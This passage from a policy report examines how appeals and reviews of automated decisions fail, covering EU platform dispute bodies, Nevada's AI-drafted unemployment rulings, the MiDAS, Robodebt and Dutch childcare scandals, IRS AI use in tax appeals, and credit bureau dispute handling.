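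### What the gap between internal and outside review supports

Platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of internal complaints, while the Appeals Centre disagreed with them in 59% of the cases it reviewed. Internal reviewers being too lenient towards their employer, or AI repeating its own mistakes, could explain this gap, but so could several other factors.

Selection alone could make wrong decisions a much larger share of outside disputes than of all rejected complaints because, as with first appeals, people with a good case may be more likely to go further. Campaign groups may strengthen this effect by choosing clear violations. Three of them brought more than 1,000 of the cases that the Appeals Centre reviewed, and it disagreed with the platform in 68% of those cases. If they brought exactly 1,000, it disagreed in about 54% of the rest.

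Missing content explains much of the difference between 39.1% and 85.5%. It does not explain the 59%, which excludes defaults, but it could still distort that figure in either direction. If platforms send content mainly when they expect to win, the outside body sees too few of their mistakes. This is a particular concern for suspended accounts, where the 35% rate comes from a small and possibly unusual set of cases. But if platforms quickly restore posts they recognise as mistakes, the remaining disputes may be unusually difficult.

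Outside bodies may also disagree with platforms because they apply a different standard, even when both review a post competently. The Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of cases about reported hate speech that they had left up, but in only 31% of those about misinformation. Platforms may be worse at spotting hate speech, or the Centre may read the hate speech rules more strictly. The Centre also rejected a request from HateAid, the only one HateAid had rejected, probably because the request was about illegality and the Centre checks only platform rules.

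The figures do support the narrower conclusion that platforms' own processes leave some mistakes uncorrected, at least in the judgment of outsiders who have seen the content. The Appeals Centre alone overturned about 300 removals after reviewing the posts. Selection can explain why the percentage is high, but the Centre still found those 300 removals wrong. A different standard could explain some of these rulings, though probably not all, since the Centre was applying the platforms' own rules. In one case, Meta had removed a photographer's nude picture even though the nipples were blurred, as its rules required. Meta restored the picture after the ruling.

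None of this shows whether people or models failed to correct the mistakes. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, calls for platforms and outside bodies to exchange case information more effectively. If platforms also had to disclose whether a person or a model made each decision, outside bodies could compare how often they overturn AI reviews and human ones.

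## Welfare: AI-drafted rulings and reviews that repeated the first error

As far as published reports show, AI reviews human decisions in Nevada's unemployment appeals. A Google model drafts the rulings, but a person still hears each appeal and signs the result. In the best-known welfare scandals, by contrast, computers made or prepared the first decisions, mostly by applying simple rules, and people were supposed to catch the mistakes.

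### From the hearing to a signed ruling

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, usually by video, where all sides can present evidence and testimony. The referee used to look up the law and write the decision alone, within 30 days. Under the new process, the Google model receives a transcript and the documents, checks them against the law and drafts a ruling. It can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The referee signs the draft if they agree with it. If they don't, they revise it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

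This differs from the usual sign-off review because the referee was at the hearing. If Ms Hale had explained there that a clerk booked two months' wages under one date, the referee might notice that the draft ignored her explanation. A caseworker who saw only the file and the draft would be less likely to notice. But the referee may have forgotten parts of a long hearing, and the published descriptions mention no requirement that referees record their own view before they read the draft. Recording a view first is the safeguard with the best experimental support.

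Cases that depend on who is telling the truth are harder. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation says in *Transforming Public Service*, its entry for a 2025 technology award, that the tool frees referees to concentrate on work such as assessing witnesses' credibility. But if an employer testifies that a worker quit and the worker testifies that she was fired, a draft that recommends an outcome has to accept one account. The model has only a transcript to go on, and the referee reads its finished argument for one side before deciding whom to believe.

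The tool also draws on a database of Nevada unemployment law and previous appeals. Past rulings can help a model apply the law consistently, but they can also pass on old mistakes. If referees had been counting back pay in the wrong month for years, the model would find many rulings with that error. The agency describes a "virtuous cycle" in which referees' decisions and feedback improve the tool. This cycle could also entrench an error if referees approved a mistaken draft and the ruling became an example for later ones.

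### How much time the drafts save

Officials' estimates of the work involved have changed considerably.

| When | Time for the draft | Time for the referee's check | Time to write a ruling without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 5 minutes | Not stated | 3 hours on average |
| May 2025 | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | 15 minutes to a day |
| March 2026 | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | 10 minutes to several hours |

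By the 2026 figures, an average ruling would take at most about 35 minutes with the tool instead of three hours. State senator Skip Daly questioned the promised efficiency because a simple ruling that a referee could write in 15 minutes would take at least as long with the tool.

Some of the claimed savings probably come from tests. In May 2025 the agency's technology chief, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the tool had made the process about four times faster, and spoke as if referees were already using it. The award entry reports that decision times have fallen by up to 75%. But according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the agency was still preparing to launch the tool in March 2026 because it had been less accurate than officials wanted. The award entry also says the tool has made decisions significantly more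 consistent, but gives no figures for consistency or accuracy.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency would save the time it wanted only if the review was "very cursory". That is probably too strong, because a referee who reached a conclusion at the hearing can save hours of legal research and writing without giving the case less thought. Shah's objection is more convincing for complicated cases. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours, which at 150 words a minute would produce a transcript of about 45,000 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take three hours, so a referee who finishes in 30 minutes has to rely on memory, notes and the model's account of the evidence.

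The agency's plan to investigate every discrepancy is a sensible way to find faults in the tool. But it could discourage referees from overriding drafts, particularly if they feel the agency is questioning their judgment.

### What the 90% threshold measures

Nevada's contract with Google required the tool to have a 90% success rate, measured by the share of its decisions that state workers judged correct. The agency tested the tool on old appeals. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, says the agency has fixed both problems, and the state wants the true accuracy to be somewhat higher than 90%.

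A 90% success rate is compatible with very different catch rates. The table shows how 100 hypothetical appeals could produce that rate, assuming for now that the state workers are always right.

| Wrong first decisions | Where the tool's ten mistakes fall | Catch rate | False-reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | All on wrong first decisions | 0% | 0% |
| 30 of 100 | All on wrong first decisions | 67% | 0% |
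| 30 of 100 | All on correct first decisions | 100% | 14% |

In the first row, the tool upholds every decision. It would pass the test but be useless to anyone with a good case. Nevada could rule this out by publishing the tool's success rate separately for first decisions that were right and first decisions that were wrong.

State workers can also be mistaken. Suppose they judge 10 of 100 test cases wrongly and the tool agrees with them on 90. If each case has two possible outcomes, the tool's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It would be 80% if the tool repeated all the workers' mistakes and made ten of its own, and 100% if it disagreed with them only where they were wrong.

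The tool might also have retrieved the answers to the old appeals instead of working them out, if its database contained the original rulings or closely related ones. Nevada would get a better estimate by testing the tool on appeals decided after the state froze the database's contents.

Whether 90% is good enough depends on how often referees err without the tool. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that states should establish that such tools are "as good as or better than a human" before using them. Nevada's threshold applies to the model's draft, but claimants receive a ruling that a referee has checked, so the useful comparison is between referees working with and without drafts on the same cases.

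The missed documents are the more worrying of the two faults found in testing. A referee can look up a law cited in the draft and see that it is the wrong one, but nothing in the draft shows that the model overlooked a document. To catch that, the referee has to remember the document or go back to the file.

### What claimants can challenge afterwards

Nevada doesn't need claimants' consent to use AI in their appeals. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, adds in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece written for The Nevada Independent after the launch, that claimants can't opt out and that it is unclear whether the agency tells them about the AI. Claimants who don't know that a model drafted the ruling have less reason to check it for an invented fact or a missing document. Telling them would take little effort, and letting them see the draft alongside the final ruling would show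 what the referee changed.

Driscoll also argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck in a process designed for speed. This is plausible, and the experiments on automation bias give it some support, but nobody has published evidence of it from Nevada. He treats the agency's decision to abandon a separate AI project for invoices as a bad sign, but it could equally be a good one, since it shows that the agency will drop a tool that doesn't work as promised.

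Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If an AI-drafted ruling contains an invented fact and the referee signs it, a court may therefore be unable to overturn the ruling. This deference makes sense when the referee has weighed the evidence personally, but it is harder to justify when the finding came from a draft that the referee checked in ten minutes.

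The agency planned for a committee to look for invented content and bias, meeting weekly while the tool was being adjusted and quarterly once it was in use. Records of referees' changes would help the committee find only the mistakes that a referee had noticed. To find the others, someone would have to decide a sample of appeals again without seeing the drafts. No published account gives the share of drafts that referees have changed since the launch, so it is too early to say how well the sign-off works. State senator Dina Neal, whose bill to increase oversight of AI failed in 2025, plans to introduce another in 2027.

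### Delay as a failure of contestability

An appeal that takes years can fail the claimant even if the final ruling is right. Someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent may lose their home while they wait, and a late payment won't restore it. Delay can also make the ruling less accurate, because witnesses forget, firms close and the payroll clerk who could explain Ms Hale's wages may have left.

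During the pandemic, new unemployment claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000. The backlog of appeals exceeded 40,000 in 2023. In June 2024 the state still had about 1,500 appeals left from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent. Under federal rules, states should decide at least 60% of first-level unemployment appeals within 30 days and 80% within 45 days.

The agency asked for the Google contract because of this backlog and a staff shortage, according to the contract summary in the Nevada Board of Examiners' *Public Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2024). The contract was worth up to $1,025,750, all federal money, and the project's total cost has since risen to $2.6 million. But the backlog had fallen below 5,000 by September 2024, before the tool was in use, so the AI can't have caused most of the reduction. Its main benefits now would be faster rulings on new appeals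 and some protection against another surge, which Stanfield also gave as a reason for the project.

AI drafting saves time on the ruling but not on the hearing, so it helps less when hearings are long. Suppose a hearing takes one hour and writing the ruling takes three. If drafting the ruling with AI and checking it takes 35 minutes instead, a referee can handle about two and a half times as many appeals. With a five-hour hearing, the gain is only about 40%. An agency could get some of the same benefit with less risk by using AI to transcribe the hearing and list the relevant laws and documents, while leaving the outcome to the referee.

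Delay at one stage can also keep people from reaching a more independent reviewer. In the UK, claimants usually have to ask the Department for Work and Pensions for a "mandatory reconsideration" before they can appeal to a tribunal. If that takes months, the claimant waits months longer for a first hearing outside the department.

### Software that checks a person's draft

The US Social Security Administration has used AI to check draft decisions in disability appeals, rather than to write them. Its Insight software, which predates the current generation of language models, flags possible errors in drafts written by people, such as inconsistent reasoning. Staff then decide whether each flag points to a real error. *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report for a US federal advisory agency, describes Insight as a tool for improving the quality of decisions.

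This arrangement avoids some of the danger in Nevada's, because the writer has to reach a conclusion before seeing the software's output. Accepting a mistaken flag can still make a good decision worse, and a draft without flags may look safer than it is. The software saves less time, since a person still has to write the decision. A benefits agency that cares more about accuracy than speed could use a modern language model in the same way, for example to flag a draft ruling that never mentions the claimant's payslips.

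### Michigan's false fraud findings

Three older scandals are useful evidence about why reviews fail, but not about how well modern AI reviews appeals, because the reviewers in all three were people.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with employers' records and looked for fraud where they differed. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. For example, a man might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose his job and claim benefits for the other eight. Spread evenly, his wages would be $500 a week, so he would seem to have hidden earnings in each of those eight weeks. Ms Hale's problem is similar because the total is right but some of the money is in the wrong period.

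The agency sent people a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking. If they didn't reply in time, MiDAS could treat the discrepancy as fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. Some found out only when the state seized their tax refunds, after the normal appeal deadline had passed.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between 2013 and 2015:

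| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, although staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. Staff still let through nearly 10,000 wrong findings. They were helping to make first decisions, not reviewing appeals, so 44% is not the share of errors that an appeal would miss. But someone who opened a file and saw an apparent overlap between wages and benefits, along with an unanswered questionnaire, would have had little reason to doubt the finding. Evidence that could clear the person was usually missing because they didn't know about the accusation.

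Claimants' lawyers and a federal lawsuit exposed the problem, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. In 2022 the state agreed to settle a class action for $20 million.

### Robodebt and the rulings that stayed private

Australia's robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual income. It divided the income in a person's tax records by 26 to estimate their earnings in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had correctly claimed a benefit in the second half, the scheme could issue them a debt.

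Before Robodebt, the process was more manual, and staff could ask an employer for payslips before raising a debt. Robodebt moved most of that work to the person who had received the benefit, sometimes years after the job had ended. If that person couldn't find the payslips, an internal reviewer who accepted averaging would have had only the same annual total, and dividing it by 26 again would have confirmed the debt.

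The external tribunal did better. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove that a person owed money. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal to the level where it would have had to defend averaging in public. It could treat each loss as an individual case and keep sending letters to everyone else. An agency with an excellent AI reviewer could do the same if nobody were responsible for applying the reviewer's rulings to similar cases.

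In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved the class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023.

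### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for closer inspection. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used nationality as a factor, and that officials who received a high-risk case had no information about why the model had selected it.

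The model helped determine whom officials investigated, but much of the financial harm came from how officials interpreted the law. They believed that a parent who couldn't account for part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit. Under this "all or nothing" approach, a parent who received €12,000 and failed to prove a €200 payment could owe all of it. Officials applied the same approach when parents objected, so rechecking the payments could confirm the demand without correcting the injustice.

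Parents could go to court, but the courts agreed with the tax authority for years. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading only in October 2019. Its judges were separate from the tax authority and could overrule it, but they repeated the error because they read the law the same way.

Parents, their lawyer Eva González Pérez, journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the affair. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

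The Dutch case is the most relevant of the three to a tool that learns from past rulings. A model with a database of Dutch judgments from before October 2019 would have found strong support for demanding the full €12,000, and a reviewer checking its citations would have found them accurate. Comparing the model's rulings with those of experienced officials wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the officials agreed with the courts. A test could have revealed it only if the people who decided its correct answers had been willing to question the accepted reading of the law.

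## Tax: automated assessments and AI in the objection process

There is little public evidence of AI deciding tax appeals. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), models help choose which returns to audit, while the documented uses of AI in the appeals office are mostly searching and summarising files. Tax is still a useful comparison because US lawmakers have tried since 1998 to keep the officials who hear appeals independent of those who assess tax.

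### From choosing audits to summarising appeals

The IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from the ten it reported in 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Of these, 43 concerned tax compliance or fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of them, a model gives a case a risk score or recommends an audit or investigation, and an official decides whether to go ahead.

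AI has a smaller documented role once a taxpayer objects. The Treasury Department's *Agency Inventory of Use Cases* (2023) lists a language-processing tool for Appeals Case Memoranda, in which appeals officers explain the outcome they recommend. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports that the IRS was introducing Agentforce, a Salesforce product, in its Office of Appeals for tasks such as searching and summarising cases. A Salesforce executive said the agents were not allowed to make final decisions, which leaves open whether they may recommend them.

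A summary can affect the outcome without recommending anything. If it leaves out a bank statement, a busy appeals officer may never look for the statement, just as a referee in Nevada might not notice that a draft ruling left out a document.

Staff cuts give officers more reason to rely on summaries. The appeals office was projected to shrink from 1,775 employees to 1,275 in 2025, according to TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress*. If the number of cases stayed the same, each remaining employee would have 39% more work. CPA Practice Advisor's *A Matter of Balance* reports that the IRS has since started hiring more appeals officers. But Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026) reports that the agency's total headcount has barely recovered from the cuts and that its chief wants an "AI-first IRS".

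The appeals office may use more AI than public documents show. The IRS could withhold 65 of its 126 projects from public lists because they were sensitive or still in research, and GAO found other tools missing even from the internal list. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

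Under India's Faceless Appeal Scheme of 2021, software randomly assigns each tax appeal to an official whose identity the taxpayer doesn't know, and the two communicate electronically through a national centre. The scheme allows the allocation software to use AI, but the official decides the appeal. Random allocation makes it harder for a taxpayer to bribe the reviewer, or for the tax office to pick a sympathetic one, but it doesn't correct a faulty case file.

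| Software | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| IRS audit models | Score cases or recommend audits | An official decides whether to audit |
| IRS income matching | Compares tax returns with reports from employers, banks and others | The IRS assesses the extra tax if the taxpayer doesn't dispute it |
| Agentforce in the IRS appeals office | Searches and summarises cases | An appeals officer, according to Salesforce's account |
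| India's allocation system | Assigns appeals to officials | The assigned official |

### How the US separates appeals from audits

Before 1998, when a large company contested an audit, IRS auditors could spend a day or more explaining their views to the appeals officer without the company present. *Expanding ex parte*, a post on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing, describes the concern behind the 1998 reform, which was that IRS staff could pass on unfavourable impressions that never appeared in the file, so the taxpayer had no chance to answer them.

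Congress responded with a 1998 law that required the IRS to ensure an independent appeals function and to prohibit private ("ex parte") contact that appears to compromise the independence of appeals officers. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2012-18* (2012) puts the law into practice. Auditors can still discuss the strengths and weaknesses of a case with an appeals officer if the taxpayer has an opportunity to take part. The prohibition doesn't cover discussion of administrative matters, such as when a case is likely to close, or contact that doesn't concern a specific case.

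The rules allow the file that reaches the appeals officer to include notes that an auditor made at the time and that were relevant to the case. *Ex Parte Communications* (2021), part of the IRS staff manual, gives an example of an auditor who breaks the rules by adding a note, on the day the case goes to appeal, that the taxpayer's representative is incompetent and lacks credibility. In a court opinion published by FindLaw, a couple named Stewart argued that notes and a letter had prejudiced the officer against them. The US Tax Court disagreed, relying on the exception for relevant notes made at the time.

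If someone breaks the contact rules, the appeals officer must tell the taxpayer what was said and give them time to reply. Some breaches may require a different officer, according to the IRS's *Appeals Case Management System (ACMS) procedure updates for IRM 8.1.10* (2025).

These rules do little for people on low incomes. Procedurally Taxing points out that the IRS processes their cases in batches, so no individual auditor knows enough about a case to influence the appeals officer. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, asked the agency to assign one examiner to each mail audit once the taxpayer responds. The IRS refused, citing the efficiency of automation. It began 515,612 mail audits in the 2021 fiscal year.

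Tax practitioners also doubt the independence of appeals officers even when no AI is involved. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #4*, practitioners report that officers may feel constrained by informal expectations and by the views of IRS lawyers and specialists. The IRS replies that such advice does not stop its appeals office from reaching its own conclusions.

The same document describes a dispute over Appeals Case Memoranda. The appeals office shares them with the IRS's compliance side, which includes its auditors, but does not automatically give them to taxpayers. The IRS says compliance staff need the memoranda because they don't attend the whole appeal conference. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants both sides to receive them or neither. AI would make this imbalance matter more, because a model could search thousands of memoranda for the arguments that succeed on appeal, and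 only the IRS would have the full set.

### When both offices use the same data, model or vendor

The contact rules apply to communication between employees, including electronically generated messages, so they would probably cover an AI-written critique of the taxpayer's case that an auditor sent to an appeals officer. But the manual doesn't treat looking up a shared database as communication, because no dialogue takes place. The exemption is sensible because both offices need the same account records, but it means a wrong figure can reach both without anyone breaking a rule.

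Better record-keeping could strengthen this link. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants the two offices' systems to exchange files so that everyone relies on "a single authoritative record". This could reduce delays and lost documents, but the appeals officer would have no separate record that might expose a mistake.

Some databases are only partly open to appeals officers. In disputes over tax collection, an officer may read the collection staff's notes up to the day they referred the case, but not later ones. The manual gives the example of an officer who breaches this rule by checking the notes again a month later and seeing that a specialist has recommended a criminal referral. An AI search tool could retrieve the same entry and include it in a summary without the officer realising where the information came from. But software could also enforce the rule better than training does, by blocking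 later entries and recording every document it opens.

The appeals office's new case system, which Salesforce is also building, makes these controls more important because the IRS expects it to allow closer collaboration with other parts of the agency in future. The IRS's *Appeals Case Management System (ACMS) procedure updates for IRM 8.7.3* (2026) says that the system's second release will cover appeals against audits. In the memo, the IRS promises "automation and analytics" but doesn't mention AI.

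A model shared by auditors and appeals officers could pass on mistakes that are not in any one taxpayer's file. GAO describes an AI project that analyses past appeals to improve audits and appeals. If appeals officers keep reversing the same kind of assessment, auditors could learn to stop making it, as appeals should help them do. But both offices could also learn old mistakes from those cases, as with Nevada's database of past rulings. Moving an appeal to a new officer wouldn't help much if that officer used the same model.

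It is less of a problem if offices share only a vendor, since each can have its own data and instructions. Still, Axios reports that the IRS's lawyers and the Taxpayer Advocate Service are also getting Agentforce. If the product tended to skip scanned attachments, the appeals office could miss a taxpayer's evidence, and so could the advocate trying to find out why the appeal failed.

IRS policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses of AI. Reviewing each tool separately could miss a fault that the tools share, so the IRS would also have to run them on the same test cases and compare their errors.

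### One payment, reported twice

Mr Reyes, a hypothetical US taxpayer, has a salaried job and earns another $12,000 from freelance design. His client pays him by credit card. The company that processes the card payments reports the $12,000 to the IRS, as it should, but the client mistakenly reports it too.

Mr Reyes declares $12,000, but the IRS's matching program adds the two reports and gets $24,000. The IRS sends him a notice proposing to tax the other $12,000, which at 22% would cost him $2,640 in income tax. If he agrees or doesn't reply, the IRS will assess the tax. This first decision is automated, but it doesn't require a modern AI model because the program only needs to compare and add numbers.

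| Review | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The matching program runs again | Confirms the assessment, because the reports still add up to $24,000 |
| A different AI model reads the same two reports | Probably confirms it, unless the identical amounts make the model suspect a duplicate |
| An official asks the client and the card processor to check their figures | Confirms it, because Mr Reyes did receive $12,000 from the client through the processor |
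| An officer relies on a summary that omits his bank statement | Probably confirms it |
| A person or a model compares the reports with his invoices and bank statement | Finds that he received only one payment of $12,000 |

The official who contacts both companies does more work than the matching program but still gets the wrong answer, because both companies have correctly reported the same payment and the official counts it twice. Robodebt had a similar fault, since the annual incomes it used could be accurate even when the fortnightly averages calculated from them were not.

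Organisational separation wouldn't help Mr Reyes either. An appeals officer who had never spoken to anyone in the matching program would still see two reports totalling $24,000. Mr Reyes needs a reviewer to compare them with his bank statement, which a model could do as well as a person.

Errors like this may be uncommon. *Most Automated Underreporter Program Notices Are Correct*, a 2008 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that most of the program's notices were accurate but that managers did not consistently act on inaccurate ones. A later TIGTA review identified cases with potentially inaccurate penalties. Both reports are old and concern initial decisions, so they can't show how many wrong assessments the appeals office corrects today.

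Taxpayers who dispute a change to their return cannot always go straight to the appeals office. In a reply to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS said that income-mismatch notices refer people to a publication explaining how to appeal. If the IRS instead changes a return using its power to correct mathematical errors, the taxpayer has 60 days to ask it to cancel the change. If it refuses, the case goes to an audit, and the taxpayer gets formal appeal rights only after the audit. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the service, disagreed that these arrangements already gave taxpayers the access to appeals she had recommended.

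Appeals also take a long time. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Appeals to Confront Both Old and New Challenges in 2026* reports that the office's cycle time, a measure of how long cases take, fell from 372 days in the 2021 fiscal year to 269 days by May 2025, but may have risen since. A model could compare Mr Reyes's bank statement with the two reports on the day he sent it. The IRS could then cancel the assessment if the documents showed a duplicate, and send the case to an officer if they did not. It would need to check a sample of the cancellations, because some people would submit forged statements.

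## Credit: disputes checked against the record that caused them

After a lender refuses a loan, the applicant can dispute the data behind the refusal or ask the lender to reconsider. The data often come from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowing records and sells reports on them to lenders. US federal law gives people a right to dispute errors in those records, but no general right to have a lender reconsider.

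The dispute process is heavily automated, but the automation regulators describe uses codes and fixed rules rather than modern AI models. The process is therefore better evidence of how a review can repeat an error than of how well AI would handle disputes.

### From a complaint to a code

Ms Novak, a hypothetical US borrower, owed $4,000 on a credit card. The bank agreed in writing to accept $2,500 and forgive the rest, and she paid. But the bank never updated her account, so its records still show $1,500 overdue, and it reports that figure to the credit bureaus. A lender then refuses her a car loan because of the reported debt.

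If she disputes the entry, the Fair Credit Reporting Act normally gives the bureau 30 days to carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation". The bureau must also send all the relevant information she provided to the company that supplied the data. Most disputes about loans and cards go through e-OSCAR, an online system that Equifax owns jointly with three other bureaus.

| Step | What happens | What can get lost |
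|---|---|---|
| Ms Novak files online | She picks a description from a menu | The fact that the bank agreed to a settlement |
| The bureau fills in a form | It turns her description into a code and should attach her documents | The settlement letter, if nobody attaches it |
| The bank checks the entry | It compares the form with its own record | Anything missing from that record |
| The bank replies | It sends a two-digit code meaning accurate, change or delete | How it checked, and whether anyone read the letter |
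| The bureau closes the dispute | It usually does what the bank's code indicates | Any conflict between the letter and the reply |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, found losses at several of these steps. Its *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax describes an online menu whose options matched less than a quarter of the company's internal dispute codes. Equifax would change a file based on someone's documents only if the documents met strict conditions, such as showing a full account number, so a genuine settlement letter that gave only the last four digits could fail. Equifax did not publish these conditions or tell people why it had rejected their documents, and its staff never reviewed most uploaded documents.

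Disputes like Ms Novak's appear in the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), part of its lawsuit against Experian. The CFPB alleges that Experian's website told people who had settled a debt to choose "Account paid in full", and that Experian then sent the supplier a general code for disputes about an account's status or history. It also alleges that Experian's staff used a specific code for settlements when disputes arrived by phone or post.

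Even with the right code, the bank may look only at its own record, see $1,500 overdue and confirm the entry. This is an extreme form of the shared case file problem, because the company that made the error reviews the dispute and checks it against the same record.

The process can still catch copying errors, where the bank's record is right but the bureau's file doesn't match it. Suppose 100 disputed entries are wrong, 60 because of copying and 40 because the bank's own record is wrong. A check against that record could catch all 60 copying errors, but it would miss the other 40, even if they were disputed again.

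This check may therefore be unable to help people who keep disputing an entry. Yet once someone had disputed an item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax's policy was to presume that further disputes were frivolous or irrelevant unless they contained new information. The CFPB found that Equifax had no adequate way to tell whether someone was disputing again because an earlier investigation had failed.

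### What the courts require

*Cushman v. Trans Union*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1997, is a leading case on whether a credit bureau may rely on the company that supplied the data. Jennifer Cushman, a student, said someone else had obtained credit cards in her name. Trans Union asked the card companies whether the identifying details in her credit file matched their records. The details matched, as they would if someone had used hers to apply, and Trans Union kept the debts in her file.

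The court held that a reinvestigation can require more than going back to the original source. How much more depends on whether the bureau knows, or should know, that the source may be unreliable, and on how the cost of checking further compares with the harm a wrong entry could do. In Ms Novak's case, the settlement letter is a reason to doubt the bank's record, and asking the bank whether it wrote the letter would cost little.

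*Cushman* still allows a bureau to rely on the supplier without a fresh review when it has no reason for doubt and further checks would be expensive. The ruling binds federal courts in only a few states, though other appeals courts have taken a similar view. Several courts have held that bureaus need not settle legal questions, such as whether a debt is valid. A bureau might argue that the effect of Ms Novak's settlement letter is a legal question, but whether the bank agreed to the settlement and received her $2,500 is a question of fact.

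### The cases against Equifax and Experian

The CFPB acted against both companies in January 2025, shortly before the change of US administration.

| | Equifax | Experian |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes handled per month | About 765,000 | Usually more than a million |
| Action | Consent order, 17 January | Lawsuit, 7 January |
| Basis | CFPB findings that Equifax neither admitted nor denied | Allegations that Experian denies |
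| Result | $15 million penalty and required changes | No judgment yet |

Besides relying on suppliers, Equifax made errors of its own. It sent some people letters saying both that it had verified an entry as accurate and that it had deleted the entry. It told roughly 250,000 people that their investigations were still in progress when they were already complete. A coding error duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 files.

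Even after a successful dispute, an entry that Equifax had deleted could return if the debt was sold and the new owner reported it, because Equifax's rules might not match it to the original debt. If Ms Novak's bank sold the $1,500 debt it mistakenly thought she owed, she might have to dispute it again, this time with a debt collector.

Under the order, Equifax may no longer adopt a supplier's reply without evaluating it. It must write rules for spotting illogical replies and track which suppliers may be failing to investigate properly. When someone repeats a dispute, Equifax must check the earlier ones before ruling against them again. It must audit a sample of disputes every quarter. It must also show people how the disputed entry read before and after the investigation. Equifax had until about May 2026 to introduce a better online dispute form.

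In October 2026, Equifax agreed to a proposed $100 million settlement of a class action over inaccurate credit scores, while denying wrongdoing, according to KIRO 7's *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). The lawsuit does not concern how Equifax handles disputes.

The CFPB alleges that Experian also accepted replies that made no sense, such as an overdue amount larger than the total debt. Sometimes Experian allegedly used fixed rules to alter the figures so that they looked consistent, without checking whether they were true. A person who saw the altered entry would have been less likely to notice that the supplier's reply was unreliable.

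Between June and December 2020, suppliers tried to remove people wrongly listed as joint users of accounts, but Experian's software rejected some of the corrections. Experian's staff reviewed these disputes and still left the errors in more than 1,700 files, according to the CFPB. If this is true, human review failed to correct those errors even though the suppliers had already provided the right information.

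Experian told Gizmodo that the CFPB's lawsuit is "completely without merit" and that the company investigates every dispute thoroughly. The court refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in 2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that the CFPB has dropped other credit reporting cases but kept this one. ProPublica (2026) found that the agency had also approved an action against TransUnion in 2024 but never brought it.

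### What the complaint figures show

The bureaus don't publish how many disputes they resolve in people's favour. The best public figures come from complaints to the CFPB, which people often make after a dispute has failed. The CFPB received 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, including 5.1 million about Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting an entry, in 40% of credit reporting complaints.

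ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the person's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025, while the rate at Equifax, which was under the consent order, did not fall similarly. This suggests that regulatory pressure affects how bureaus respond, but nobody knows how many of the complaints were justified.

The comparison is also complicated because, according to the CFPB, companies used the "non-monetary relief" category differently. The CFPB reports that the three bureaus together gave such relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The total could rise while Experian's rate fell sharply because complaints roughly doubled and the other bureaus continued to grant relief.

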